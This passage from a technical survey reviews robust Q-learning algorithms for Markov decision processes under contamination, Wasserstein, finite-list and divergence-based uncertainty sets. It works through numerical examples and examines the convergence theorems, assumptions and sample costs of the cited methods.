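where x runs over all states. (Their paper is written for costs, so the roles of minimum and maximum are reversed there.) The last term is the lowest state value in the current table, and it contains no sampling noise. Only the middle term depends on the sample, and it is an ordinary Q-learning term with a smaller weight. With R = 0.2, the risky target is 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 after the good state and 0 after the bad one. The mean is 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48, the correct robust entry for this set.

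Wang and Zou prove almost-sure convergence from a single trajectory for any discount factor below 1. Their theorem lists only the two step-size conditions, but the learner must also keep visiting every state-action pair, since an entry it never updates cannot converge to the correct value. The only extra work at each step is finding the lowest state value.

Their set has the same R at every pair, which affects how actions compare. If the safe action in the example could also be contaminated, its entry would fall to 0.9 × 0.8 × 8 = 5.76, below the risky action's 6.48, and the robust learner would choose the risky one. A contaminated transition can lead to the worst state from anywhere, so an action gains no advantage from never leading there under the nominal model. The convergence argument does not require a common R, so a user who trusts the safe transition can set R to zero for that pair,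 as the example does, and the update still converges.

According to Wang and Zou, Roy and co-authors (2017) dealt with the unknown nominal model by replacing the uncertainty set with a relaxed one that does not depend on that model. This made an online algorithm possible, but the relaxed set is no longer centered on the training environment, so it may protect against the wrong changes. Wang and Zou also attribute the strict condition on the discount factor to this relaxation, and they say the condition rules out discount factors close to 1, which many practical problems need. With the contamination set, the learner can estimate the actual set from its current sample, and the contraction factor is just γ because the weights 1 − R and R add up to 1.

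### Wasserstein balls

Unlike KL and χ² balls, Wasserstein balls can contain distributions that put probability on next states the nominal model never produces. The Wasserstein distance depends on how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. States are points in space, and each unit of probability moved from x to y adds ‖x − y‖^q to a total, where the user picks the order q. The distance is the q-th root of the smallest possible total. Neufeld and Sester point out in the 2024 version of their paper that a nominal model estimated from historical data puts all its probability on outcomes that have already occurred, and the user may not want to assume that nothing else can happen. They add that a KL ball can be the better choice if the user is confident about which outcomes are possible.

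Neufeld and Sester (2023), in *Robust Q-Learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty*, build their update on the dual form of the worst case. Let f(y) be the reward for arriving in state y plus the discounted value of y in the current table. The worst-case expectation of f over a ball of radius ρ is

max over λ ≥ 0 of { E₀[min_y (f(y) + λ‖s′ − y‖^q)] − λρ^q }

Here s′ is the next state under the nominal model. The adversary may replace it by any other state y but pays a price of λ per unit of moving cost, and ρ^q is the budget that the ball grants it. At each step, the algorithm first computes the price λ_t that maximizes this expression for the current pair and the current table. It then samples s′ and moves the entry towards the target

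min_y (f(y) + λ_t‖s′ − y‖^q) − λ_tρ^q

In the running example, let q = 1, let the good and the bad state be a distance of 1 apart, and leave the other states out as possible destinations. A radius of 0.2 then lets the adversary move 0.2 of probability, as in the total variation set. After discounting, f is 9 for the good state and 0 for the bad one, and the best price is λ = 9. The target is 9 − 9 × 0.2 = 7.2 after the good state and 0 − 9 × 0.2 = −1.8 after the bad one, and

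0.9 × 7.2 + 0.1 × (−1.8) = 6.3

which is the correct robust entry. The target for the bad state is lower than any value the action could really have, but the average is right.

The learner must fix λ_t before it observes s′. For a fixed λ, the expression is linear in the nominal distribution, so the sampled target has the right mean. If the learner instead observed s′ first and then chose the best λ for that one sample, it would still use λ = 9 after the good state and get 7.2, but after the bad state it would use λ = 0 and get 0 instead of −1.8. The average would be 6.48, and the optimistic bias would return.

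Given this property, the proof consists of checking the conditions of the general theorem. Neufeld and Sester conclude that the table converges to the optimal robust table with probability one if the step sizes at every pair satisfy the two usual conditions. These conditions hold if the step sizes shrink suitably with the number of visits and the process keeps returning to every pair. In their experiments, the learner picks a random action one time in ten.

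The algorithm, however, chooses λ_t to maximize an exact expectation under the nominal distribution, so it needs that distribution as an input and cannot run on samples alone. In the coin-tossing example, this distribution is binomial with known parameters. In the stock-price example, it is built beforehand from the frequencies in about 2,200 daily returns. The theorem holds for trajectories drawn from the nominal distribution, so a user who has only an estimate must draw the trajectories from that estimate. The theorem does not cover a learner that samples from the real environment and updates its estimate of the distribution along the way.

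This requirement removes much of the reason for sampling. To find λ_t, the algorithm computes a maximum that, by the dual form, equals (TQ)(s, a), the exact robust update for the current pair. It then discards this number and uses a random target whose mean is that number. A user could avoid the noise by putting the number straight into the table. The theorem proves that the update is correct for Wasserstein balls, but it does not show how to learn when the nominal distribution is unknown.

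### Finite lists of models

In *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty*, Sester and Decker suggest that the candidate models on the list might come from different estimation methods, stress scenarios or expert judgments. They argue that balls often include many distributions that nobody considers plausible, whereas a list contains only the cases the user wants to guard against.

The simplest method, drawing one next state from each candidate model and using the lowest target, gives a target that is too low on average. Suppose the list for the risky action contains the nominal model, which gives the good state probability 0.9, and the shifted model, which gives it probability 0.7. The lowest target is 9 if both samples are good, which has probability 0.63, and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 5.67 instead of the correct 6.3. Taking a minimum over separate noisy estimates favours those that are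 low by chance. This makes the learner too cautious, whereas the plug-in bias for balls makes it not cautious enough.

The algorithm of Sester and Decker avoids this by choosing the model from old data and evaluating it on a new sample. At each step it does the following for the current state and action:

1. Using the transition frequencies recorded so far for every candidate, it computes the expected target under each and selects the model with the lowest one.
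2. It draws a next state from every candidate independently.
3. It performs an ordinary Q-learning update with the next state from the selected model, and the process moves to that state.
4. It adds the samples from all candidates to the recorded frequencies.

The new sample played no part in the selection, so its target has the correct mean for the selected model. But the selection may be wrong. If the learner mistakes the nominal model for the worst one, the mean risky target is 8.1 instead of 6.3. As samples accumulate, the frequencies approach the true probabilities, and the learner eventually selects the worst model or one that is almost as bad. The remaining bias goes to zero in a way that does not change the limit. The paper's theorem states that the table converges with probability one to the optimal robust table, under the usual step-size conditions at every state-action pair.

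Unlike the other robust methods, this one needs a simulator for every candidate, so the learner does not learn about bad environments from experience in a good one. It must also store the transition frequencies for each candidate, so the algorithm is not model-free even though its update looks like Q-learning. With the 1,000 states and 10 actions of the earlier example, two candidates require storing 20 million numbers. If the user knows the candidate distributions exactly, the learner can skip the estimation and select the worst model directly. It could then also compute the exact robust update, as with a known Wasserstein ball.

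Sester and Decker also give a finite-sample bound. Let n be the number of visits to the least visited pair, K the number of models, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and C a bound on the size of the rewards. With step sizes of the form 1/(t + 1), where t counts the visits to a pair, the largest error in the table is, according to the February 2026 version of the paper, with probability at least 1 − δ no more than the sum of three terms:

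- starting error: (‖Q₀‖ + C/(1 − γ)) / (n(1 − γ)), where ‖Q₀‖ is the largest entry of the initial table in absolute value
- sampling noise in the updates: 2C/(1 − γ)² × √(2 ln(2|S||A|/δ) / n)
- errors in the estimated models: C/(1 − γ)² × √(2 ln((2^|S| − 2) K|S||A|/δ) / n)

The first two terms describe the error of the learning process. The third is present only when the user doesn't know the candidates. For large problems the third term dominates, because the logarithm of 2^|S| grows in proportion to the number of states, whereas the logarithm in the second term hardly grows. The number of models matters little, since it appears only inside a logarithm.

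However, the bound cannot be right as printed. It fails for two states that alternate forever, with one action, one candidate model, a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.9. Nothing is random, and both correct entries are 10. If the table starts at zero, the entries are still more than 2 too low after a million visits to each state, but the bound's three terms add up to only about 0.9 for δ = 0.05. The mistake seems to be in the first term, which assumes that the starting error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Each target includes the next state's entry, which still has most of its own starting error, so the error shrinks only in proportion to n^−0.1 with these step sizes. This example does not contradict the almost-sure theorem, which gives no rate of convergence.

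A finite list can also approximate an infinite set of distributions. To approximate a Wasserstein ball, Sester and Decker keep only the distributions in the ball whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/m. They prove that for large m the resulting robust table differs from that of the full ball by at most a constant times m^(−1/q). Sets described by a few parameters are easier to cover. If the next state follows a binomial distribution whose success probability lies in an interval, a list of evenly spaced success probabilities is enough. For a general ball, the user must know its center to make the list, which can be very long. With ten possible next states and probabilities in steps of 0.1, the grid has 92,378 distributions for each state-action pair, and the ball may contain a large share of them.

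## How can a simulator remove the bias?

Larger batches shrink the plug-in bias but never eliminate it. Liu and colleagues eliminate it by choosing each batch's size at random, and most batches are small. The method requires a simulator because the learner must be able to request 2, 16 or 4,096 next states for the same state and action. It is a form of multilevel Monte Carlo that Blanchet and Glynn described in 2015 for estimating nonlinear functions of expectations.

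The method starts by writing the exact worst case as an infinite sum: the average one-sample estimate, plus a correction for going from one sample to two, plus a correction for going from two to four, and so on. Since a learner can't compute infinitely many corrections at every update, it picks one at random, computes it, and divides it by the probability of having picked it. On average, this gives the whole sum.

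### A random batch size

Let v(s′) again be the largest entry of the current table in state s′. To estimate the worst-case expectation of v for one state-action pair, the learner does the following:

1. It draws a level N from 0, 1, 2 and so on, with P(N = n) = g(1 − g)^n. The user sets the parameter g, between 0 and 1. (Liu and colleagues write ε for it.)
2. It requests 2^(N+1) next states from the simulator.
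3. It computes the plug-in estimate from the whole batch, from the odd-numbered samples and from the even-numbered samples. The correction Δ is the first estimate minus the average of the other two.
4. Its estimate of the worst case is v(s′₁) + Δ / P(N), where s′₁ is the first sample.

The Q-learning target is the reward plus γ times this estimate. Liu and colleagues treat the reward the same way, because their adversary can change the reward distribution too.

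Take the risky action and the χ² set of radius 0.25, for which the exact worst case is 7.5 before discounting. At level 0 the learner sees two next states. If they are the same, all three plug-in estimates agree and Δ is zero. If one is good and one is bad, the whole batch gives 2.5 and the two halves give 10 and 0, so Δ = 2.5 − 5 = −2.5. This happens with probability 0.18, so the first correction averages −0.45. That is exactly the gap between the average one-sample estimate, 9, and the average two-sample estimate, 8.55. (For the KL set with the same worst case, the first correction averages −0.38.)

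| Level | Samples | Average plug-in estimate | Average correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8.55 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 4 | 8.24 | −0.31 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.95 | −0.29 |
| 3 | 16 | 7.72 | −0.23 |
| all higher levels | 32 or more | falls to 7.5 | −0.22 in total |

The corrections add up to −1.5, which brings the one-sample average of 9 down to 7.5.

The general proof uses the same cancellation. Let A(m) be the average plug-in estimate from m samples. Each half of a level-n batch is itself a batch of 2^n independent samples, so the average correction at level n is A(2^(n+1)) − A(2^n). The learner picks level n with probability P(N = n) and divides by that same probability, so the level contributes exactly this difference to the mean of the estimate. The mean is therefore

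A(1) + [A(2) − A(1)] + [A(4) − A(2)] + [A(8) − A(4)] + …

In the sum up to any level, every term cancels except the last A. As the batch grows, the observed frequencies approach the nominal probabilities, and A approaches the exact worst case.

Convexity justifies exchanging the average with the infinite sum. The worst case is a convex function of the center of the set, so the estimate from a whole batch is never above the average of the estimates from its two halves. Every correction is therefore zero or negative, and when all terms have the same sign, the order of summing and averaging doesn't matter. This makes the estimator unbiased for every g between 0 and 1. For a contamination set, the worst case is linear in the center, so every correction is zero.

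Dividing by P(N) can produce extreme targets. Let g = 5/8 and suppose the learner draws level 3, which has probability 0.033. If one half of the 16 samples contains no bad states and the other half contains two, Δ is −0.57, and dividing it by 0.033 gives −17.3. With a good first sample, the estimate is 10 − 17.3 = −7.3, although no state is worth less than 0. About 13% of the batches at this level split this way.

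### The limit theorem and its conditions

Because of such targets, the easy proof that ordinary Q-learning keeps its table bounded doesn't carry over. Liu and colleagues instead prove a bound on the variance of the whole target,

variance ≤ C (1 + ‖Q‖²)

where ‖Q‖ is the largest entry of the current table in absolute value. The constant C depends on the radius, on g and on the nominal distributions, but not on the table. This is the kind of noise that the stochastic approximation theorem of Jaakkola and colleagues permits. Since the target is also unbiased and the robust Bellman operator is a contraction, that theorem applies, and the table converges to the optimal robust Q table with probability one.

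The result holds under these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and γ is below 1.
- Rewards lie between 0 and a fixed maximum.
- The uncertainty set is rectangular, with a KL ball of positive radius around each nominal transition distribution and each nominal reward distribution.
- The simulator returns independent samples from the nominal distributions for any state-action pair.
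- In every round, the learner updates all pairs.
- The step sizes satisfy the two usual conditions.
- g is below 1/2.

Liu and colleagues exclude from the variance proof the case where the lowest possible reward has a nominal probability of exactly e^(−ρ). They suggest avoiding this case by adding some randomness to the radius. Their argument for next states does not need this exclusion.

Unlike the Wasserstein method of Neufeld and Sester, this algorithm never uses the nominal probabilities. The learner can also discard each batch of transitions after the update. But the last assumption, that g is below 1/2, means the algorithm needs a very large number of samples from the simulator.

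### What an update costs

Level n costs 2^(n+1) next states and comes up with probability g(1 − g)^n. The expected number of next states per update of one pair is therefore

2g × [1 + 2(1 − g) + (2(1 − g))² + …]

If g is above 1/2, the ratio 2(1 − g) is below 1 and the sum is 2g/(2g − 1), which gives 5 next states at g = 5/8. If g is 1/2 or less, the terms do not shrink and the expected number of next states for a single update is infinite. The theorem of Liu and colleagues covers only values of g in this second range.

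Every update uses a finite number of samples. At g = 0.49, nearly half of all updates use two next states, about one in 840 uses more than 2,000, and about one in 700,000 uses more than two million. The average number per update never settles over a run, because sooner or later a new batch is larger than all the earlier ones combined. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, call the algorithm infeasible for this reason.

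That verdict is too harsh for values of g just below 1/2. At g = 0.49, the chance that a batch exceeds x samples falls roughly like x^(−0.97), so the total number of samples needed for k updates typically grows like k^1.03, barely faster than k. At g = 0.25 it grows like k^2.4, which makes long runs impractical. Liu and colleagues ran their algorithm with g at 0.49 and 0.499, and avoided smaller values because of the number of samples. They also tried 0.5 and 0.6, which their theorem does not cover.

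### Making both cost and variance finite

Liu and colleagues restrict g in order to keep the variance finite. The square of the term Δ / P(N) has the expected value

Σ over n of E[Δ_n²] / (g(1 − g)^n)

where Δ_n is the correction at level n. This sum is finite only if the squared corrections shrink faster than (1 − g)^n. Liu and colleagues bound the error of the whole batch and the errors of the two halves separately. Each error is of order 2^(−n/2), so their bound on E[Δ_n²] is of order 2^(−n). For the sum to be finite, 1/2 must then be smaller than 1 − g, so g must be below 1/2. The expected cost is finite only if g is above 1/2, so with this bound no value of g works.

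In 2023, Wang and colleagues found a sharper bound. The share of good states observed in a whole batch is the average of the shares in its two halves, f₁ and f₂. If the worst case were a linear function of the share, the estimate from the whole batch would equal the average of the estimates from the halves, and Δ would be zero. Δ therefore comes only from the function's curvature, and for large batches it is roughly proportional to (f₁ − f₂)². The difference between the two shares is of order 2^(−n/2), so Δ_n is of order 2^(−n) and its square is of order 4^(−n).

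With this bound, the variance is finite if 1/4 < 1 − g, that is, if g < 3/4. Any g between 1/2 and 3/4 therefore gives a finite variance and a finite expected number of samples. The target is still unbiased, so the same limit theorem applies with suitable step sizes. Apart from the different g, the main change to the algorithm is that Wang and colleagues draw separate levels for the reward and the next state, which doubles the expected number of samples to 4g/(2g − 1).

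With a larger g, each update needs fewer samples on average but is noisier. In their analysis, the total number of samples is smallest at g ≈ 0.646, and they use 5/8 for convenience. The number of samples per update still varies widely. Its variance is finite only if 4(1 − g) is below 1, so it is infinite for every g in the permitted range. At g = 5/8, about one update in 6,800 draws at least 1,024 next states for a single state-action pair.

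### The smallest transition probability

The sharper bound requires the worst case to be a smooth function of the nominal distribution. For a KL set, it has a kink at the point where the adversary becomes just strong enough to put all the probability on the worst state. In the example, this happens at a radius of ln 10. Wang and colleagues stay away from the kink by assuming

1 − e^(−ρ) ≤ p_min / 2

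where p_min is the smallest non-zero probability in the nominal model, including reward probabilities if rewards are random. The risky action has p_min = 0.1, so the assumption allows a KL radius of at most 0.051. This excludes the radius of 0.092 used in the example. At 0.051, the adversary can lower the probability of the good state from 0.9 to 0.79, which gives a risky entry of 7.13, barely below the safe action's 7.2.

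The restriction seems stricter than the method needs. Wang and colleagues remark that their argument extends to all but finitely many radii, and they conjecture that the same bounds hold without the assumption.

Rare states also matter because the curvature argument describes Δ well only if both halves of the batch contain every possible next state in roughly the right proportion. Eight samples of the risky action miss the bad state with probability 0.43, and 64 samples miss it with probability 0.001. If p_min were 0.001, the learner would need batches of several thousand samples to make a miss equally unlikely. In the proof, Wang and colleagues apply the curvature bound when all observed frequencies are within p_min/4 of the true ones. For all other batches, they use only the fact that such batches are unlikely.

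The bound on the variance is proportional to p_min^(−6). Four of the six powers arise because the bound depends on the fourth power of the relative difference between the halves, and a given difference in frequency is relatively larger for a rarer state. The other two come from the curvature of the dual form. At p_min = 0.1 the factor is a million, though the actual variance can be far smaller than the bound. The step sizes in Wang and colleagues' finite-sample theorem also depend on p_min, which the user normally doesn't know, and they list estimating it as future work.

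### Cutting off the highest levels

A small bias does little harm, so the learner can also ignore the levels that require the most samples. Wang, Zou and Wang (2024), in *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis*, set g = 1/2 and choose a highest level N_max. If the learner draws a higher level, it requests a single next state and leaves out the correction.

The sum of corrections now stops at N_max, so the terms cancel to leave A(2^(N_max+1)). The truncated estimate thus has the same mean as a plug-in estimate from 2^(N_max+1) samples. It needs far fewer samples on average, because at g = 1/2 each level adds exactly one to the expected number. This version draws one extra sample for the uncorrected estimate, so the expected total is N_max + 2. With N_max = 9, the learner gets the bias of a 1,024-sample batch, about 0.002 in the example, from an average of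 11 next states. The target is much noisier than an estimate from 1,024 samples, but shrinking step sizes average out the noise.

If N_max stays fixed, the table converges to the same slightly wrong limit as with plug-in batches of 2^(N_max+1) samples. To bring this limit close to the optimal robust table, the paper sets N_max to 2 log₂ T, where T is the planned number of updates. For 10,000 updates, each estimate then has the same bias as a plug-in estimate from 200 million samples, but uses fewer than 30 next states on average. A longer run needs a higher cutoff, which must be chosen before the run starts.

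They prove finite-sample bounds for total variation, χ² and KL sets of any radius. They do not need the smoothness assumption because the cruder bound on the corrections, of order 2^(−n), is enough when the number of levels is finite. At g = 1/2, each level adds at most a roughly constant amount to the variance, so the variance grows at most in proportion to N_max. Dropping the smoothness assumption matters for total variation sets, because their worst case has kinks wherever the adversary uses up one state's probability and must start on the next.

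The dual form for total variation is worth checking before implementation, because the paper defines the distance as half the sum of absolute differences but uses a formula for the full sum. This allows the adversary only half the stated radius. In the example, a radius of 0.2 would give a worst-case expectation of 8 instead of 7, and the risky action's entry would be 7.2, the same as the safe action's.

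### Fixed batches and recentering

The simplest alternative doesn't use random levels. The first of Wang and colleagues' two 2024 algorithms uses the ordinary plug-in estimate with a fixed batch of n next states for every state-action pair. They bound the final error by the sum of a starting error that shrinks with the number of updates k, a bias that shrinks with n, and a noise term that shrinks with the square root of nk.

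The bias falls like 1/n, where n is the batch size, while averaging reduces the noise only in proportion to the square root of the total number of samples. With a million samples per state-action pair, the learner could make 1,000 updates with batches of 1,000. The bias and the noise would then both be of order 1/1,000, so removing the bias entirely would gain little. The user also knows beforehand how many samples each update will need.

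Their second algorithm reduces the noise with a method that Wainwright developed for ordinary Q-learning. It divides learning into epochs. At the start of an epoch, the learner stores a copy Q̂ of its table and estimates the robust update of this copy once, from a large batch. During the epoch, it draws a smaller batch for each update and uses the target

T_small(Q) − T_small(Q̂) + T_large(Q̂)

where T_small and T_large are the plug-in versions of the robust Bellman operator for the small and the large batch. Both of the first two terms use the same small batch. When Q is close to Q̂, most of their sampling error cancels.

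Suppose the learner must also learn the value of the good state, and its estimate was 9 when the epoch began and is now 10. For the χ² set, the exact worst case is 6.75 under the old table and 7.5 under the new one. A small batch of two samples gives 10, 2.5 or 0 with the new table and 9, 2.25 or 0 with the old one, so the difference is 1, 0.25 or 0, with an average of 0.855. If the large batch is accurate, the recentered estimate averages 6.75 + 0.855 = 7.605. The plain two-sample estimate has a bias of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 3.0, and recentering reduces both by a factor of ten, to 0.105 and 0.3.

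The size of the large batch quadruples from one epoch to the next, which halves its noise. Wang and colleagues prove that, with the prescribed settings and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest error after l epochs is at most 2^(−l)/(1 − γ). This bound holds with a probability that the user chooses. At γ = 0.9, seven epochs are enough for an accuracy of 0.1. Even the small batches are large, since their prescribed size is proportional to 1/(p_min³(1 − γ)²), which is 100,000 in the example before multiplying by a constant and some logarithmic factors.

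The theorems for both algorithms require a KL radius below p_min/24. Wang and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that large sets produce overly cautious policies, and they think the constant 24 could be improved. For the risky action, the limit is about 0.004. An adversary with this radius can lower the probability of the good state only to 0.87, which leaves the risky entry at 7.84. The risky action is still the better choice, so in this example the theorems cover only sets too small to change the decision.

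## How can the algorithm converge from a single trajectory?

Unlike a learner with a simulator, a learner on a single trajectory chooses only its next action, sees one next state and has to carry on from there. Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier batch methods assume a learner that can query any pair on demand, so they do not work on trajectory data. In the running example, a batch of 16 next states for the risky action would take 16 separate visits to the starting state. (For the trajectory to return there at all, suppose that the environment restarts after every try.)

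The learner could in principle save the next states from successive visits until it had a full batch, because each is an independent draw from the nominal distribution. But with random batch sizes, it might have to wait thousands of visits before updating an entry once, and Liang and colleagues object that the memory requirement has no upper limit. Contamination sets avoid the problem because a single sample gives an unbiased target. For χ² sets, Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, attribute the difficulty to the robust target containing the square root of an average, which one transition cannot estimate without bias.

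Liang and colleagues give up on unbiased targets. Their learner updates after every sample, but it keeps running averages of the quantities under the root, so the bias shrinks as the averages improve. (For total variation sets, Jiao and Li use resampling instead, replacing high-valued next states with a fixed state.)

### Four numbers per pair, three speeds

The method covers the whole Cressie–Read family of divergences. Its parameter k is 2 for the halved χ² divergence used earlier, and as k approaches 1 the divergence approaches KL. The worst-case expectation of the next state's value v over a ball of radius ρ has the dual form

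max over η of { η − c (E₀[(η − v)₊^m])^(1/m) }

with m = k/(k − 1) and c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k). These formulas need k above 1. They don't work at k = 1 itself, where m is infinite, so the algorithm can only approximate a KL set. For a given radius, a larger k gives a milder worst case. To lower the good state's probability from 0.9 to 0.75, the adversary needs a radius of 0.092 in the KL limit, 0.125 at k = 2 and 0.181 at k = 3.

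For each state-action pair, the learner stores the Q entry, the dual variable η and two running averages, Z₁ and Z₂. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that makes 40,000 numbers. After each visit to a pair, it uses the next state s′ to update that pair's four numbers in this order:

1. Z₁ ← (1 − ζ₁) Z₁ + ζ₁ (η − v(s′))₊^m
2. Z₂ ← (1 − ζ₁) Z₂ + ζ₁ (η − v(s′))₊^(m−1)
3. η ← η + ζ₂ (1 − c Z₁^(1/m − 1) Z₂)
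4. Q ← (1 − ζ₃) Q + ζ₃ (r + γ (η − c Z₁^(1/m)))

Here v(s′) is again the largest entry of the current table in state s′. The shortfall (η − v)₊ is the amount by which the next state's value falls below η. At k = 2, Z₁ averages the squared shortfall and Z₂ averages the shortfall. The bracket in the third line estimates the slope of the dual expression, so the update moves η towards the value that maximizes that expression. The fourth line is a Q-learning update that uses the current value of the dual expression as its estimate of the worst case.

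The step sizes shrink at different rates. One choice that satisfies the conditions is

ζ₁ = 1/(1 + n^0.6), ζ₂ = 1/(1 + n^0.8), ζ₃ = 1/(1 + n)

where n counts the steps. All three have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. The averages move fastest and the Q table slowest.

With k = 2 and ρ = 0.125, the risky action's best η is 15 and its correct entry is 6.75, as before. The shortfall is 5 in the good state and 15 in the bad one, so Z₁ should be 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 225 = 45 and Z₂ should be 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. Since c = √1.25, the slope is 1 − √1.25 × 6/√45 = 0, and η stays at 15.

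Suppose the learner has these values and takes one more sample with ζ₁ = 0.1, leaving η at 15. If it samples the good state, Z₁ falls to 43 and the Q target is 6.90, while if it samples the bad state, Z₁ rises to 63 and the target is 5.51. The targets average 6.763, slightly above 6.75, and this small bias remains because the square root is concave. As ζ₁ shrinks, Z₁ moves less with each sample, and the bias disappears.

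Without the averages, the bias would remain. If the learner used only the newest shortfall, the ratio of the shortfall to the square root of its square would be 1. For every sample, the slope would then be 1 − √1.25, or about −0.12. This would push η down from 15 until it settled near 10. The risky entry would converge to about 7.99, and the learner would choose the risky action.

### The proof by differential equations

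When the steps are small, the random fluctuations largely cancel, and the estimates follow a smooth path that a differential equation describes. Time in this equation is the sum of the step sizes, so it passes at a different rate for each of the three speeds. Between steps one million and two million, 0.69 units of time pass for the Q table, 12 for η and 201 for the averages. The averages therefore have ample time to settle while the table changes modestly.

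Liang and colleagues extend Borkar's theory of two-speed algorithms to three speeds and analyse one clock at a time, starting with the fastest.

On the fastest clock, η and Q hardly move, so the proof treats them as constants. Each average then follows an equation of the form

dZ/dt = (expected new term) − Z

and approaches its expected value exponentially.

On the middle clock, the averages have already settled at the right values for the current η, and Q can still be treated as fixed. The update of η therefore follows the exact slope of the dual expression. That expression is concave, so it has no separate local peaks, and η climbs to the best value for the current Q.

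On the slowest clock, both have settled. By the dual form, the fourth update then follows

dQ/dt = TQ − Q

where T is the robust Bellman operator. Suppose the largest error in the table is e. By contraction, every entry of TQ is within γe of its correct value. The entry with the largest error therefore moves back towards its correct value at a speed of at least (1 − γ)e, and the largest error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−(1 − γ)t). The table approaches Q*, the only fixed point.

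The two speeds separate slowly. With the step sizes above, the table's step size is about n^(−0.2) times that of η after n steps. This ratio is still 0.06 after a million steps and reaches 0.01 only after ten billion. The proof requires the ratio to go to zero, but not at any particular rate.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem states that Z₁, Z₂, η and Q converge with probability one to their correct values. The correct Q is the optimal robust table for the chosen Cressie–Read set. The setting has finitely many states and actions, deterministic rewards between 0 and 1, and a rectangular set. The remaining conditions are in the appendix, and users can verify only some of them.

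The step sizes can be checked directly, but a misprint in the first version of the condition in the appendix reverses the order of the three speeds, which would make the averages slowest. The later general theorem and the paper's own examples give the correct order. The constants also matter, because they can reverse the order early in a run. In the paper's Cliffwalking experiment, the step size was ζ₁ = 1/(1 + 0.1n^0.6) for the averages and ζ₂ = 1/(1 + 0.01n^0.8) for η, so η took larger steps than the averages for the first 100,000 of three million steps. A limit theorem allows this because its conclusion doesn't depend on any finite number of initial steps.

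The user can also ensure boundedness by clipping Q and η, a step that the proof adds but the printed algorithm lacks. Clipping keeps every Q entry between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and η between 0 and c/(c − 1) times that limit. In the example, the upper limits are 10 and about 95. The correct values lie within these ranges, so clipping doesn't change the solution.

The condition on visits is more serious, because the written proof covers only the synchronous case, in which the learner updates every entry at every step. This requires a simulator that supplies a next state for every state-action pair, rather than a trajectory. Liang and colleagues say that the extension to updating one pair at a time follows Tsitsiklis. However, his theorem concerns a single table with unbiased noise, whereas this algorithm has three coupled sets of estimates and a bias that disappears only gradually. The extension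 is plausible, but the paper doesn't prove it.

Any such extension must require the learner to keep returning to every pair. Infinitely many visits are not enough if the step sizes depend on the overall step count. For example, if the learner visits a pair only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the pair's Q step sizes add up to less than 2, so its starting error never vanishes. This problem does not arise if every pair receives a positive share of the visits in the long run. Choosing random actions some of the time helps, but users must also know that every state remains reachable. Visit counts from a finite run can reveal a neglected pair, but they cannot prove that the learner will keep returning to all of them.

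The samples on a trajectory depend on one another because each step starts in the state where the previous one ended. The proof treats the noise as martingale differences, meaning that its average is zero given everything that happened before. This holds for the next state because the environment draws it afresh once the state and action are fixed. The dependence affects which state-action pair the learner updates next, and the synchronous proof leaves that out. Users also have to trust that the state contains everything relevant to the next transition. If it leaves something out, the draws are no longer independent of the past given the current state and action.

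Zeng and Doan (2024), in *Accelerated Multi-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, develop a general theory for dependent samples and any number of speeds, and name the method of Liang and colleagues as an application. They note that research on three or more speeds remains limited. Their main theorem requires strong monotonicity, which means that once the faster variables have settled, the pull on each variable towards its target must be at least proportional to its distance from that target, measured by sums of squares. The robust Bellman operator doesn't always satisfy this, because a sweep can increase the sum of squares, as in the earlier example with eleven states. Zeng and Doan acknowledge that some of their applications lack this property and need a separate analysis.

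The two remaining conditions concern the dual problem, and Liang and colleagues list them without checking them separately. The first, smoothness, requires the update functions to be Lipschitz, which means that a change in the inputs alters the output by at most a constant times that change. But the update of η contains a negative power of Z₁, which grows without limit as Z₁ approaches zero. Z₁ should reach zero for the safe action, because its next state always has value 8, which makes the best η 8 and the shortfall zero. The algorithm also starts with all estimates at zero, so the first update of η divides by zero unless the programmer adds a rule for this case, such as setting the slope to 1.

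The algorithm may still converge for such actions, but the proof as written doesn't show that it does. Users who know that some action always has the same outcome can tell that the condition fails. A small lower limit on Z₁ would restore smoothness but add a small bias.

The second is that every table must have a single best η. The paper refers to the maximizer without showing that it is unique, and a concave function can have more than one. At k = 2, this happens only if the next states with the lowest value have a total nominal probability of exactly 1/(1 + 2ρ). For the risky action, it happens at a radius of 4.5, the smallest at which the adversary can move all the probability to the bad state. Every η from 0 to 10 then gives the same worst case of 0. At larger radii the best η is unique, but Z₁ is zero there and smoothness fails again. Only finitely many radii produce multiple maximizers,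 so an arbitrary choice will almost certainly avoid them, although users can't confirm this without the nominal probabilities.

### Charging for distance

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation*, change the objective to avoid these difficulties. They argue that the dual of the problem with a hard radius can have unbounded gradients, so stochastic gradient methods come without a convergence guarantee. In their penalised formulation, the adversary may choose any next-state distribution p but pays λ for each unit of divergence D from the nominal one. The robust update becomes

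r + γ × min over p of { E_p[v] + λ D(p, p0) }

When λ is small, the penalty for deviations is small and the policy is cautious. As λ grows, the problem approaches the ordinary one. The update is still a γ-contraction because, for any given p, the penalty is the same for both tables compared in the proof, so it cancels.

For the full χ² divergence, the dual form is

max over η of { η + λ − E₀[(η + 2λ − v)₊²] / (4λ) }

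Because the expectation isn't inside a square root, one sample gives an unbiased estimate of both the expression and its slope for a fixed η, so the learner doesn't need Z₁ and Z₂. It stores two numbers per pair and updates η faster than Q. With λ = 1.5, the best η for the risky action is 9. The Q target is then 8.85 after the good state and −12.15 after the bad one, and the average is 0.9 × 8.85 + 0.1 × (−12.15) = 6.75, the same entry as with a hard χ² radius of 0.25. However, the individual targets are much noisier than those of the three-speed method.

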